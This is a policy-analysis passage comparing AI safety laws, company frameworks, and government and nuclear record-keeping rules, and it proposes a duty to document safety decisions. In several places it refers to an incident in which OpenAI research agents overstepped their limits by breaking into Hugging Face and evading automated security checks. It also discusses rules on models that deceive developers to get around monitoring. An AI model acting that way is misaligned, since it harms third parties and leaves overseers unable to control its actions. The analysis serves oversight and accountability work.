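According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to require yearly independent audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Large developers will also have to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency and report critical incidents within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

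METR describes the audit as procedural. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, and does not judge whether its models are safe. The audit report must explain any material deviation from the framework and the reasons for it, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

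This duty to produce is strong, but the law does not require the developer to record the reason for a deviation at the time, so an auditor in 2028 may have to ask people what they remember. After the audit, the developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The public, the emergency agency and the attorney general receive a redacted copy, and the agency and the attorney general can request access to the full text. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

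| Rule | What a company must write | How long it must keep it | Who may see it | Does it reach an individual instruction? | Start and maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs; technical and quality-management documents | Logs at least 6 months; documents 10 years | National authorities | No, apart from the names of people who verify a biometric match | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; €15 million or 3% of turnover |
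| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models, through the Code of Practice | Framework, model reports, incident reports, key risk decisions | At least 10 years; incident documents at least 5 | AI Office; the public in summary where needed | Partly, through "key decisions" and reasons for departing from the framework | Duties 2 August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026; €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | Framework, release reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports | Unredacted text of redacted documents, 5 years | The public, with redactions; Office of Emergency Services | No | 1 January 2026; $1 million per violation |
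| New York RAISE Act | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California | The public, with redactions; an office in the Department of Financial Services | No | 1 January 2027; $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California, plus a yearly audit report | Audit report, for the model's deployment plus 5 years | The public, with redactions; emergency agency and attorney general | Only if an auditor reports it as a material deviation | 1 January 2027, framework and audit 1 January 2028; $1 million, then $3 million |

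### Models that never leave the company

The EU AI Act's duties apply once a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI says it never did that with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so The Next Web concluded that the duties may not apply to it. The Act's text strongly supports this reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and Article 2 exempts research and testing before that point.

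There is also an argument that the Act covers internal use. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, exempts certain models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but not to override it. The Code counts use by the signatory itself as "use" and requires signatories to protect against sabotage and escape by their own models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says only that the European rules "arguably" cover internal use.

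The exclusion looks like the stronger argument for a research model that a company never intends to release. But the intrusion also involved another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had placed that model on the EU market by then, the Code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have been five days after the company learned of the model's involvement.

The state laws cover more of what happens inside the company. New York's law applies to a developer once it starts training a large enough model, even if it never releases one, and computing power used in later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold. California and New York both require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A large enough model used only for internal research is therefore covered, but it doesn't trigger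 a release report, because New York's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The regulator may learn about it only from a periodic summary.

The Hugging Face intrusion would not clearly have counted as a critical safety incident either. Most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR and Redwood found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web. But the category excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could point out that ExploitGym was an evaluation, and a regulator could answer that it was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

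Neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies what developers should disclose in internal-use reports, a gap that Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) criticize in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Delaney and colleagues tried to fill it with a reporting standard meant to work in California, New York and the EU. The standard is advisory, and they acknowledge that parts of it go beyond the legal minimum.

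Their standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The safety case must separately cover AI systems that misbehave on their own initiative and employees who misuse them. For each, the developer presents evidence about whether they could do serious harm (means), are inclined to (motive) and could do it undetected (opportunity). The developer must also set out the strongest counterarguments to the safety case's conclusion and explain any evidence left out.

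A system is in scope if it poses more risk than anything the developer has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If a change or serious incident later undermines the safety case, the developer has 14 days to send the regulator an update. A quarterly report covers the combined effect of small changes.

This standard would have covered the OpenAI tests, since OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its usual filters. If OpenAI had treated the alert of 27 June as undermining its safety case, the update would have been due on 11 July, the day the break-in at Hugging Face began. But on-call staff advised on 27 June that the run could continue, so they probably would not have treated the alert that way.

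Under the standard, a developer would report whether AI systems take part in decisions such as signing off a training run, whether the company logs all interactions with its internal models, and whether sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. A regulator would learn that a two-person rule exists, but not which two people approved a particular run. The standard also treats a new system prompt as a minor change that can wait for the quarterly report. That is reasonable for most edits, but the developer would have reported the 3:15 a.m. rewrite of Grok's prompt as a routine update, if at all.

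Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures with similar limits. Developers would disclose which internal uses they prohibit, roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are, what they plan to do when a model behaves worryingly, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. These disclosures describe how decisions are normally made, so they would not reveal that someone skipped the review on a particular occasion.

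### What the companies promise

State laws are making company frameworks binding. A large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law in California now, and will do so in New York from 2027 and in Illinois from 2028. If a framework included a promise to record every waiver, a state could fine the company for failing to do it. But as Delaney and colleagues note, California and New York set no minimum standard for these frameworks. If a company's framework promises little about records, those states have few record-keeping commitments to enforce.

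METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve developers' frameworks in December 2025. All twelve had some provision on accountability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set conditions for halting a model's development, while xAI set conditions only for halting deployment.

The frameworks differ in how clearly they identify the person who decides. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework leaves approval to an internal governance body and names no officer. Meta promised in its framework to stop development if a model "is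 assessed" to have reached a critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate, but that commitment does not specify who makes the assessment.

OpenAI promised to document the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and to let employees request a summary. As worded, the promise does not require a chief executive who overrules the group to write down why, and a member's disagreement goes on record only if the group mentions it in its reasoning. The group also deals mainly with capability levels and safeguards, so a question from on-call staff about whether to stop a test run would probably not reach it.

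Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and published a long Risk Report that month. Delaney and colleagues took many of their indicators from reports of this kind. A Risk Report presents a case that the company's models are safe, but it could do so without mentioning that a manager had switched off a monitor for a weekend. Anthropic also runs checks in the 24 hours before it first deploys a model internally, as it did with Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. This review is a natural place for a decision record, since the work has to wait for approval.

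Company boards are the usual readers of whatever records exist. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also informed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power to elect directors. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has since let METR see existing internal materials and ask the company written and spoken questions about a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. This went further than the law required, and Anthropic could decline next time.

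The policies cover large exceptions better than small ones. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but promised to acknowledge the change publicly first, which would leave a very visible record. Smaller exceptions, such as switching off a protection for a single test, are much more common, and that promise does not require anyone to record them.

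xAI's framework avoids the problem of exceptions by promising less. It outlines procedures that xAI "may utilize" to manage risk. A company can hardly depart from a procedure that it never said it would follow, so there would be no departure to record. A careful lawyer might prefer that wording now that breaking a framework can cost $1 million.

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Meta signed even though it had refused the European Code. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it could lead companies to record more approvals,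 because auditors usually want evidence that a control has worked in particular cases.

### The missing duty

None of these rules clearly requires a company to record a safety-relevant instruction. The American laws cover documents such as frameworks, release reports and incident notices, so they don't cover an instruction that never appears in one. The European Code mentions key decisions, but it lets the company judge which ones are key and doesn't require it to record names or objections, or to make the entry when the decision is made.

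If all of these laws had been fully in force on 7 July 2026 and had covered OpenAI's research model, OpenAI would have had to give regulators a framework, periodic summaries of its internal risks and perhaps an incident report. An auditor would also have visited within the year. OpenAI could probably have met every American requirement without recording who approved the restart, on what grounds, or whether anyone objected. In Europe, its duty to record these details would have depended on whether it regarded restarting a set of tests as a key decision.

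The missing part is the duty to document, so longer retention or wider access for regulators would not help much by itself.

Regulators could clarify or extend some record-keeping duties without new legislation. The Code's drafters urged the AI Office to supplement the Code with guidance, which could define key decisions to include waivers, refusals, stops and restarts, and specify what each entry must contain. New York's new office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical incident. It is less clear whether a power over reporting would let the office require companies to create internal records, and a developer that opposed such a rule would probably challenge it in court.

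## Written orders in government and secret programmes

Since 1991, American law has required the president to approve covert actions in writing before they begin. A covert action is a government attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. Such actions need secrecy at least as much as AI development does, so the rule counts against the idea that some decisions are too sensitive to record.

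### The president's finding

Under 50 U.S.C. 3093, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the U.S. president must determine, before authorising a covert action, that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The document that sets out this determination is called a finding.

A finding must list every department or agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it, and state whether the government expects to use outsiders, such as a foreign government, to pay for the action or carry it out. It can't authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute.

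A president's finding doesn't have to include the evidence, the alternatives or any adviser's objections, so it would leave blank much of the five-stage form that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. But it would show who decided and what they decided, which OpenAI's account of the June alert does not.

If the country has to act at once, the president can approve an operation before a finding exists. Someone must make a written record of the decision at the time, and a full finding must follow as soon as possible, within 48 hours at most. Outside this emergency rule, a finding cannot authorise anything that has already happened, so one signed after the deadline would cover only what came afterwards.

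The president must also notify Congress in writing of any significant change to an approved action, or any significant new undertaking under an earlier finding. To judge whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider factors including the risk to life, the cost and whether it needs wider legal authority. This is a sensible way to treat a standing instruction, because an operation can grow a great deal after somebody approves it.

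Section 3093 sets no penalty for a president who ignores it, but the next section of the Code forbids any agency to spend money on a covert action until the president has signed or otherwise issued a finding. An official who controls the budget therefore has good reason to ask whether a finding exists.

The definition is the weak point because it excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, as well as traditional diplomatic, military and law-enforcement work. An official who wants to avoid a finding can argue that an operation belongs in one of those categories, much as an AI company can argue that a restart was not a "key decision" under the European Code.

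### Telling Congress without telling everyone

Normally the president must report a finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. The chairman of each committee receives a signed copy.

In extraordinary circumstances the president can restrict the finding to eight people: the chairman and senior minority member of each committee, and the two party leaders in each house. The president may also include other congressional leaders. The president must give written reasons for the restriction. The remaining committee members are told that a restricted finding exists and given a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must either give them access or send the eight leaders a new statement of reasons. The president must also record which members received the finding and on what date.

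A president can also act without notifying the committees in advance, but must then inform them "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute does not define "timely," which makes this the easiest part of the procedure to abuse.

Congress did not add the 180-day limit, the list of recipients or the requirement to report findings in writing until 2010. The Congressional Research Service (2019), which advises Congress, cites observers who described restricted intelligence notifications in one period as oral and often cursory. An earlier edition, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018), describes certain notifications as briefings with no written record or note-taking. A member of Congress briefed this way would struggle to prove later what officials had left out.

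### The finding that Poindexter destroyed

Several of these rules make most sense as a response to the Iran–Contra affair. In 1985 and 1986, President Reagan's administration secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. Officials diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

The CIA helped ship HAWK antiaircraft missiles to Iran in November 1985. According to Lawrence Walsh's Office of the Independent Counsel, which investigated the Iran-Contra affair, the CIA then sought a presidential finding to authorise its involvement retroactively. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, presented one to Reagan on 5 December, and Reagan signed it.

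Nobody made a copy of the finding, even for the CIA, which had asked for it, and the original went into a safe at the National Security Council. About a year later, when the arms sales were becoming public, Poindexter destroyed it. In testimony to Congress, which Brown University reproduces, he accepted that he had done so because he thought the finding would be a significant political embarrassment to the president. He also recalled one or possibly two other retroactive findings, and said the practice had always made him uncomfortable.

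Reagan said he did not remember signing the finding (Los Angeles Times, 1987), which left the man who had destroyed it as a main witness to its existence. According to the Office of the Independent Counsel, Attorney General Edwin Meese told a meeting on 24 November 1986 that the HAWK shipment was possibly illegal but that the president "didn't know". The finding would have shown that Reagan knew within weeks of the shipment.

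Investigators eventually learned more from private notes that no rule about findings had required. These notes partly substituted for an official record, but they became available about five years late. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), Walsh's final report relied heavily on handwritten notes that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had withheld until late 1991. His notes and those of Reagan's chief of staff indicated that Meese had led an effort to deny falsely that the president knew about the shipment.

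Most of the legal consequences did not last. The Office of the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* concluded that high-ranking officials had violated laws and executive orders. Poindexter was convicted on five counts, and Oliver North, a National Security Council aide at the centre of the affair, was convicted on three. The National Archives records that an appeals panel vacated all of these convictions. It vacated North's because his immunized testimony to Congress had tainted his trial. President George H. W. Bush pardoned Weinberger before he could be tried.

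Before 1991, Congress relied partly on informal promises. The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes an agreement between the Senate committee and William Casey, the director of central intelligence, on how he would report covert actions. In 1986 the two sides added a promise of advance notice before an ongoing operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time. They reportedly did so several months after Reagan signed another finding, on 17 January, that authorised secret missile transfers to Iran. The committee did not know about those transfers when it negotiated the addition.

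A bill in a Senate Intelligence Committee document proposed requiring written findings, with an exception for urgent action, in wording close to the present statute's. Congress enacted the rules in August 1991. The ban on retroactive approval would have prevented the December finding from authorising the November shipment. The clause on outsiders fits an operation that used Israel and private businessmen. Because the committee chairmen receive signed copies, Poindexter could not have eliminated the finding by destroying a single original. However, the chairmen receive their copies only when the president reports the finding, so delayed notice could still leave the document with the people it might embarrass.

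### When a British official asks for a direction

A covert-action finding depends on the president to start the written record. British and German rules give part of that responsibility to a subordinate who doubts an order.

Every British government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* requires this official to judge proposals by four standards: regularity (the spending has legal and parliamentary authority), propriety (it meets high standards of public conduct), value for money, and feasibility.

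Suppose a minister wants a new railway station in a town with hardly any passengers. The accounting officer decides it would be poor value and first looks for a way to fix the plan. If that fails and the minister still wants the station, the accounting officer must ask for a formal written direction and specify which standard the plan fails. An oral direction must be confirmed promptly in writing. The accounting officer then carries it out "without further ado".

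The accounting officer must promptly send the request, the direction and other relevant papers to two parliamentary committees, the head of the National Audit Office and the Treasury. The government also publishes the request and direction on its website unless the public interest requires confidentiality. A confidential direction still goes to the same recipients, with an estimate of when it can be published, so the minister and the official are not the only people who know about it.

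A direction makes the minister responsible for the choice to proceed and protects the accounting officer from blame for the failing already identified. But it does not make improper spending proper, and it is no defence if a court finds the spending unlawful. When circumstances change, the accounting officer has to consider whether a new direction is necessary.

Public records show only part of how often officials use the procedure. *Ministerial Directions*, the government's online collection, says there has been a presumption of publication since 2011, but it lists no directions from 2011 to 2014. Ministers may have dropped proposals that would have needed a direction, officials may have been reluctant to ask for one, or some directions may have been confidential. A parliamentary question asked for yearly totals, including confidential directions. The Treasury's answer, reproduced by Parallel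 Parliament, explained the procedure but gave no totals.

A direction is also written only if somebody objects. If everyone at OpenAI agreed that testing should restart on 7 July 2026, a rule modelled on directions would have produced no record. The Treasury partly addresses this problem by requiring the accounting officer for each of the government's major projects to write an assessment against all four standards, even when there is no dispute, and publish a summary.

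### The German right to written confirmation

Section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Servants Act makes civil servants personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do on duty. A civil servant who doubts that an order is lawful must raise the concern with their immediate superior without delay. If the superior upholds the order and the doubt remains, the civil servant must take the concern to the next superior. If that person confirms the order, the civil servant must carry it out but is freed from responsibility for it. The civil servant can demand the confirmation in writing.

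The exceptions are orders that violate human dignity and orders to commit what the civil servant can recognise as a crime or regulatory offence. A superior's signature does not protect a civil servant who obeys one of these. If danger leaves no time to reach the higher superior, the immediate superior can confirm an order.

Under the Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the federal justice ministry, civil servants who breach their duties intentionally or through gross negligence must compensate their employer for the damage. If several cause it together, each is liable for the whole amount. A culpable breach is also a disciplinary offence. The written confirmation helps protect subordinates from these consequences by letting them prove that responsibility passed to a superior.

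The German procedure deals only with whether an order is lawful, while a British accounting officer can also object that a legal plan is wasteful or won't work. A rule limited to unlawful orders might not have helped the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring. Under a British-style rule that included safety among its standards, the executives would have had to put their reply about the schedule into a signed direction, with copies to people outside the project.

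The German confirmation also stays within the hierarchy, since Section 63 does not require anyone to tell parliament, an auditor or the public about it. And civil servants have to ask their superior for it, which can be uncomfortable. British accounting officers are in an easier position because the rules oblige them to request a direction, so they can tell the minister that they have no choice.

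### The CIA's interrogation tapes

A written order with a name on it can still do great damage to the record. Hellerstein (2011), in *Order Denying Motion to Hold Defendant Central Intelligence Agency in Civil Contempt*, describes such a case, drawing largely on the CIA's own cables and emails. He was the federal judge in a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups seeking government records on the treatment of detainees.

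Between April and December 2002 the CIA filmed interrogations of two detainees, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, on at least 92 videotapes. Twelve of the tapes showed what the agency called enhanced interrogation techniques. The interrogators had begun filming partly to protect themselves. Abu Zubaydah had been wounded during his capture, and they wanted a record of his medical care in case he died.

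A CIA lawyer watched the tapes and reported in January 2003 that the agency's written cables described the methods accurately and that there was "nothing remarkable" about the interrogations. In May, staff of the CIA's inspector general watched them too, counted 83 uses of the waterboard, and found that interrogators had applied it differently from how the Justice Department's legal opinion described it. Fifteen tapes were blank, nearly blank or broken. Both could have been right about what they checked, since a cable can accurately describe a method that departs from the approved one, but nobody can now go back to the tapes to find out.

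By November 2005 Hellerstein had repeatedly ordered the CIA to identify or produce relevant records, and he later ruled that it should have disclosed the tapes. On 8 November, CIA field staff cabled headquarters for permission to destroy them, on the grounds that the inspector general no longer needed them and the agency's lawyers had found the written cables accurate. Jose Rodriguez, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, approved the request in writing and added that there was no legal requirement to keep the tapes. A cable the next day confirmed that the tapes had been destroyed.

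Purely as a decision record, this is better than anything OpenAI has published about the July restart. It identifies the approver and gives the grounds and the dates. But some of the grounds were shaky. An internal email of 10 November described John Rizzo, the agency's top lawyer, as upset, apparently because nobody had consulted him. A second email that evening reported that the White House counsel, Harriet Miers, had asked to be told before anyone acted. Its writer suspected that someone had lied to Rodriguez about getting the necessary clearances, or that Rodriguez had misstated the facts. A former CIA official later said that Rodriguez had acted against the advice of agency lawyers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. won’t charge CIA officers in destruction of tapes* (2010).

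The first email also recorded a motive missing from the formal approval. According to the email, Rodriguez told the CIA's director, Porter Goss, that any trouble over destroying the tapes would be nothing compared with the trouble if the public saw them. Goss reportedly agreed with the decision after the fact. When people have to give reasons on a form, they tend to give the ones they are willing to sign.

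The CIA publicly acknowledged the destruction only in December 2007, after the press had learned of it. Government lawyers disclosed in a March 2009 letter that 92 tapes had been destroyed, as the Los Angeles Times' *CIA destroyed 92 tapes of terror suspects* reported. A prosecutor, John Durham, began investigating in January 2008 and decided in November 2010 not to bring criminal charges over the destruction, the Department of Justice announced.

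In October 2011 Hellerstein declined to hold the CIA in contempt, reasoning that it had largely made up for its failure by producing other documents and that a contempt finding would serve no purpose. But he had allowed the agency to withhold the documents about what the tapes showed, on national security grounds. The CIA had to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees and costs, as it had already agreed to do. No criminal charges resulted, although the record of who approved the destruction was nearly complete.

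Two safeguards might have saved the tapes. The first is a rule against ever deleting an original recording because a written summary exists. This rule applies directly to an AI company that has an incident report and many agent transcripts. The second is a requirement that everyone said to have approved a deletion sign for it personally, in which case Rizzo would have found out a day or two earlier.

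### Choices for an AI rule

The American, British and German procedures differ on almost every point that the drafter of an AI rule would have to settle.

| Choice | US covert-action finding | British ministerial direction | German written confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the action; no retroactive approval | After the official objects, before work proceeds | After the civil servant objects, before obeying |
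| Signatory | The president | The minister | The higher superior who confirms the order |
| Contents | The decision, the agencies taking part, any use of outsiders | The order to proceed, with a request specifying the standard not met | Confirmation of the disputed order |
| Recipient | Intelligence committees, or eight congressional leaders | Two parliamentary committees, the auditor, the Treasury and usually the public | The civil servant who asked |
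| Emergency rule | Written record at the time; finding within 48 hours | Oral direction, promptly confirmed in writing | The immediate superior can confirm |

The ban on retroactive approval is the most useful American feature. A frontier developer under the same ban could still write up a forgotten decision months later, but it would have to label the document as a recollection, and the missing approval would remain a breach. Tying funding to written approval would also transfer well. A training run depends on computing power roughly as a covert action depends on funding, so the software that allocates computing power could block any high-risk run that lacks the reference number of a signed record.

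A 48-hour grace period looks too long for AI. OpenAI's agents were back on the public internet within about a day of the July restart. If the emergency rule had covered that restart, the paperwork would not yet have been due.

The finding describes the scope of what the president approved, and the request for a direction records the objection. An AI company's record needs both, which neither document provides alone. At least one copy should also go to someone the signatory cannot order to destroy it. Choosing that person and protecting the company's secrets are separate problems.

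### Where a company differs

Congress can refuse to fund a covert action, and a parliamentary committee can question an accounting officer in public. Both have their own reasons to care about the records they receive, but a company's board may want the model released on time as much as the chief executive does. Sending records to a more independent reader would take a law or a contract.

Company employees also have less protection than civil servants. German civil servants have strong protection against dismissal, and a British accounting officer who demands a direction is following Treasury rules. Private American companies can dismiss most of their employees without giving a reason. An engineer who asked a vice-president to sign a risky order would take a greater personal risk, so a right to demand written orders would need to include protection against retaliation.

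A signed order also protects an employee less in a company than in government. The German state can release its civil servants from responsibility because it wrote the rules that made them responsible. An AI company can promise not to blame an engineer, but it cannot waive the claims of a third party whose computers its agents damaged, and its promise does not bind a prosecutor.

A covert action is unauthorised without a finding, and agencies may not spend money on it. Companies, however, do not need special permission for most of what they do, so running a test without a decision record is an ordinary business activity unless a legislature makes the record a condition of running the test.

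The number of decisions also differs. A president can personally sign for covert actions because the statute reserves findings for matters important to national security. If a chief executive had to sign each of the hundreds of decisions that can precede an AI release, the signature would soon mean very little. Engineers and managers who understand the particular test would have to sign for most decisions, as they do for technical approvals in nuclear and space programmes.

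## Signed approvals in nuclear, biological and space programmes

American nuclear plants have had to put safety instructions in writing since 1970. The requirement is in Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces. It covers everything staff do that affects the safety functions of a plant's equipment, from designing a pump to repairing one.

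Criterion V of *Appendix B to Part 50*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires staff to carry out such work according to documented instructions, procedures or drawings. Criterion VI requires authorised people to review and approve each change to those documents. They must belong to the organisation that approved the original unless the company designates another. The current version must also reach the place where people do the work.

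Under Criterion XVII, an inspection or test record must identify the inspector or the person who recorded the data, what they observed, whether the result was acceptable, and what was done about any deficiency. A related rule, 10 CFR 50.71, requires letters, drawings and specifications to keep their stamps, initials and signatures, according to the text on FindLaw.

Appendix B also requires that the people who do the checking have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" and direct access to the managers they need. The company still pays them, but their job requires them to resist if a nuclear executive answers a safety worry by pointing to the schedule, as OpenAI executives reportedly did.

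### A plant change from proposal to file

Another rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a plant's owner make some changes without asking the NRC first, provided the owner records why permission wasn't needed. The owner must compare each change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it can withstand.

Suppose an engineer proposes replacing the old analogue controllers on a plant's two emergency cooling pumps with digital ones. The new controllers would start a pump in ten seconds instead of eight.

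The engineer first checks the technical specifications, which are binding operating limits attached to the plant's licence. They allow twelve seconds, so the licence can stay as it is. The *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59*, by the NRC's inspector general, calls this step the applicability review. The engineer then screens the change by considering whether it could harm what the equipment is designed to do. Either a slower start or new software might, so the proposal needs a full written evaluation. If the proposal had "screened out", the engineer would have had to document that decision only in proportion to its importance to safety.

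The evaluation applies eight criteria, set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The owner needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident happens, how likely safety equipment is to malfunction, or how bad the consequences of either would be (four criteria);
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
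- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation in the safety analysis report.

The digital controllers fail this criterion because both would run the same software, so a single bug could stop both pumps. That would be a malfunction with a new result, since the safety analysis had only considered losing one pump. The engineer decides to replace only one controller, and the revised proposal passes all eight criteria.

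Someone other than the original designer checks the design, and authorised staff approve the work instructions. The instructions can include a hold point, where work stops until a designated person consents. For example, after an electrician fits a controller, an inspector who did not do the work examines it and signs the record.

The owner must keep the record of this change, including the written evaluation, until the plant's licence ends, which may be decades away. It has to keep records of procedure changes, tests and experiments for only five years. At least every 24 months, the owner must also send the NRC a report with a brief description of the change and a summary of the evaluation. When the NRC justified these retention periods, it called the records vital because they concern changes it never approved in advance.

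The rule covers only changes that the owner makes, so it doesn't require anyone to keep the abandoned proposal for two digital controllers, although the reason for abandoning it might be the most useful thing in the file. If a colleague thought that even one digital controller was a mistake, the rule doesn't require the evaluation to record her objection either.

Even so, this is probably the best model here for an AI rule, because it makes a company explain why a change is small enough to make without permission. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why it could run ExploitGym without its usual filters. But an AI developer would first need a baseline, something like the safety case that Delaney and colleagues propose, before anyone could tell whether a change departed from it.

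### The 2026 proposals

On 1 July 2026, following a presidential order of May 2025, the NRC announced a proposal to loosen these rules. Owners could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change some methods of analysis that now need NRC review, if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking them, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

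*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), by the NRC's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the figures. A change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core. If the new controller raised the estimate from 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.03 × 10⁻⁵, the increase would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is under the limit. Separate limits apply to large early releases of radioactive material and to the plant's total risk, and the owner must still keep adequate safety margins and layers of protection.

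A number is easier to check than the word "minimal", but its accuracy depends on the model that produced it. The committee raises this problem but points to decades of experience with such estimates, which AI developers don't have. Nobody could have calculated in June 2026 how much a message board shared by AI agents added to the yearly probability of a break-in, so an AI rule would have to rely on written reasons for now.

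The same proposal includes an optional, shorter set of quality-assurance criteria for plants that repeat an earlier design without changing its safety equipment. The committee thinks these criteria would serve the same purpose as Appendix B for such plants, but warns that removing detailed requirements could introduce new weaknesses. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that a further proposal in September would reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. The nuclear regulator now considers some of its own rules excessive, which matters to any legislator who borrows them.

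### Breaking the rules in an emergency

Plant staff sometimes have to break a licence condition to keep people safe. Section 50.54(x), in the text on eCFR, allows a reasonable departure when it is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and no adequate alternative within the rules is immediately apparent. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator, at least, must approve the departure before anyone acts. (At a plant that has permanently closed, a certified fuel handler can do so.)

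The NRC licenses senior operators individually and can suspend or revoke a licence for reasons such as a false statement in the application or a wilful violation. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. The senior operator can decide alone, so the decision doesn't have to wait for a more senior manager.

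The approval does not have to be in writing before anyone acts. But another section, 10 CFR 50.72, requires the plant to notify the NRC within an hour of departing from its technical specifications in this way, and a written report follows. When the commission was considering the emergency rule, Commissioner Thomas Roberts urged the NRC to weigh the circumstances carefully before punishing anyone for using it. Operators who expected punishment might hesitate in an emergency.

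A manager can't use 50.54(x) to avoid the expense of a shutdown. If obeying a limit would force a shutdown with no safety benefit, the plant can ask the regulator to suspend enforcement of the limit temporarily, under a procedure described in NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*. An operator on shift can approve a departure that protects the public, but the plant needs the regulator's agreement for one that mainly keeps it running. An AI company could similarly let the on-call engineer break any rule to stop a run, but require approval from someone outside the project to break a rule to continue it.

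Plants built to the NRC's newer earthquake criteria must shut down after a strong enough earthquake. Before restarting, the owner must show the commission that necessary equipment has suffered no functional damage. OpenAI did not have to show anything similar to anyone outside the company before its restart on 7 July 2026.

### What the nuclear evidence shows

Most of the available evidence concerns compliance. NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists inspections that found failures to meet the records criterion, including one at an Oregon ironworks and one at a French tube maker, both in 2014. The list shows that inspectors find bad records, but not whether better records would have prevented an accident. Comparing plants doesn't help much either, because every American plant has worked under Appendix B for decades, during which equipment and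 training also improved.

Keeping and reviewing safety records does not always stop flawed equipment from going into service. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant without a licence amendment for the replacement as a whole, relying on evaluations under 50.59. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. The plant never reopened. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's inspectors had missed an opportunity to identify weaknesses when they reviewed the evaluations in 2009.

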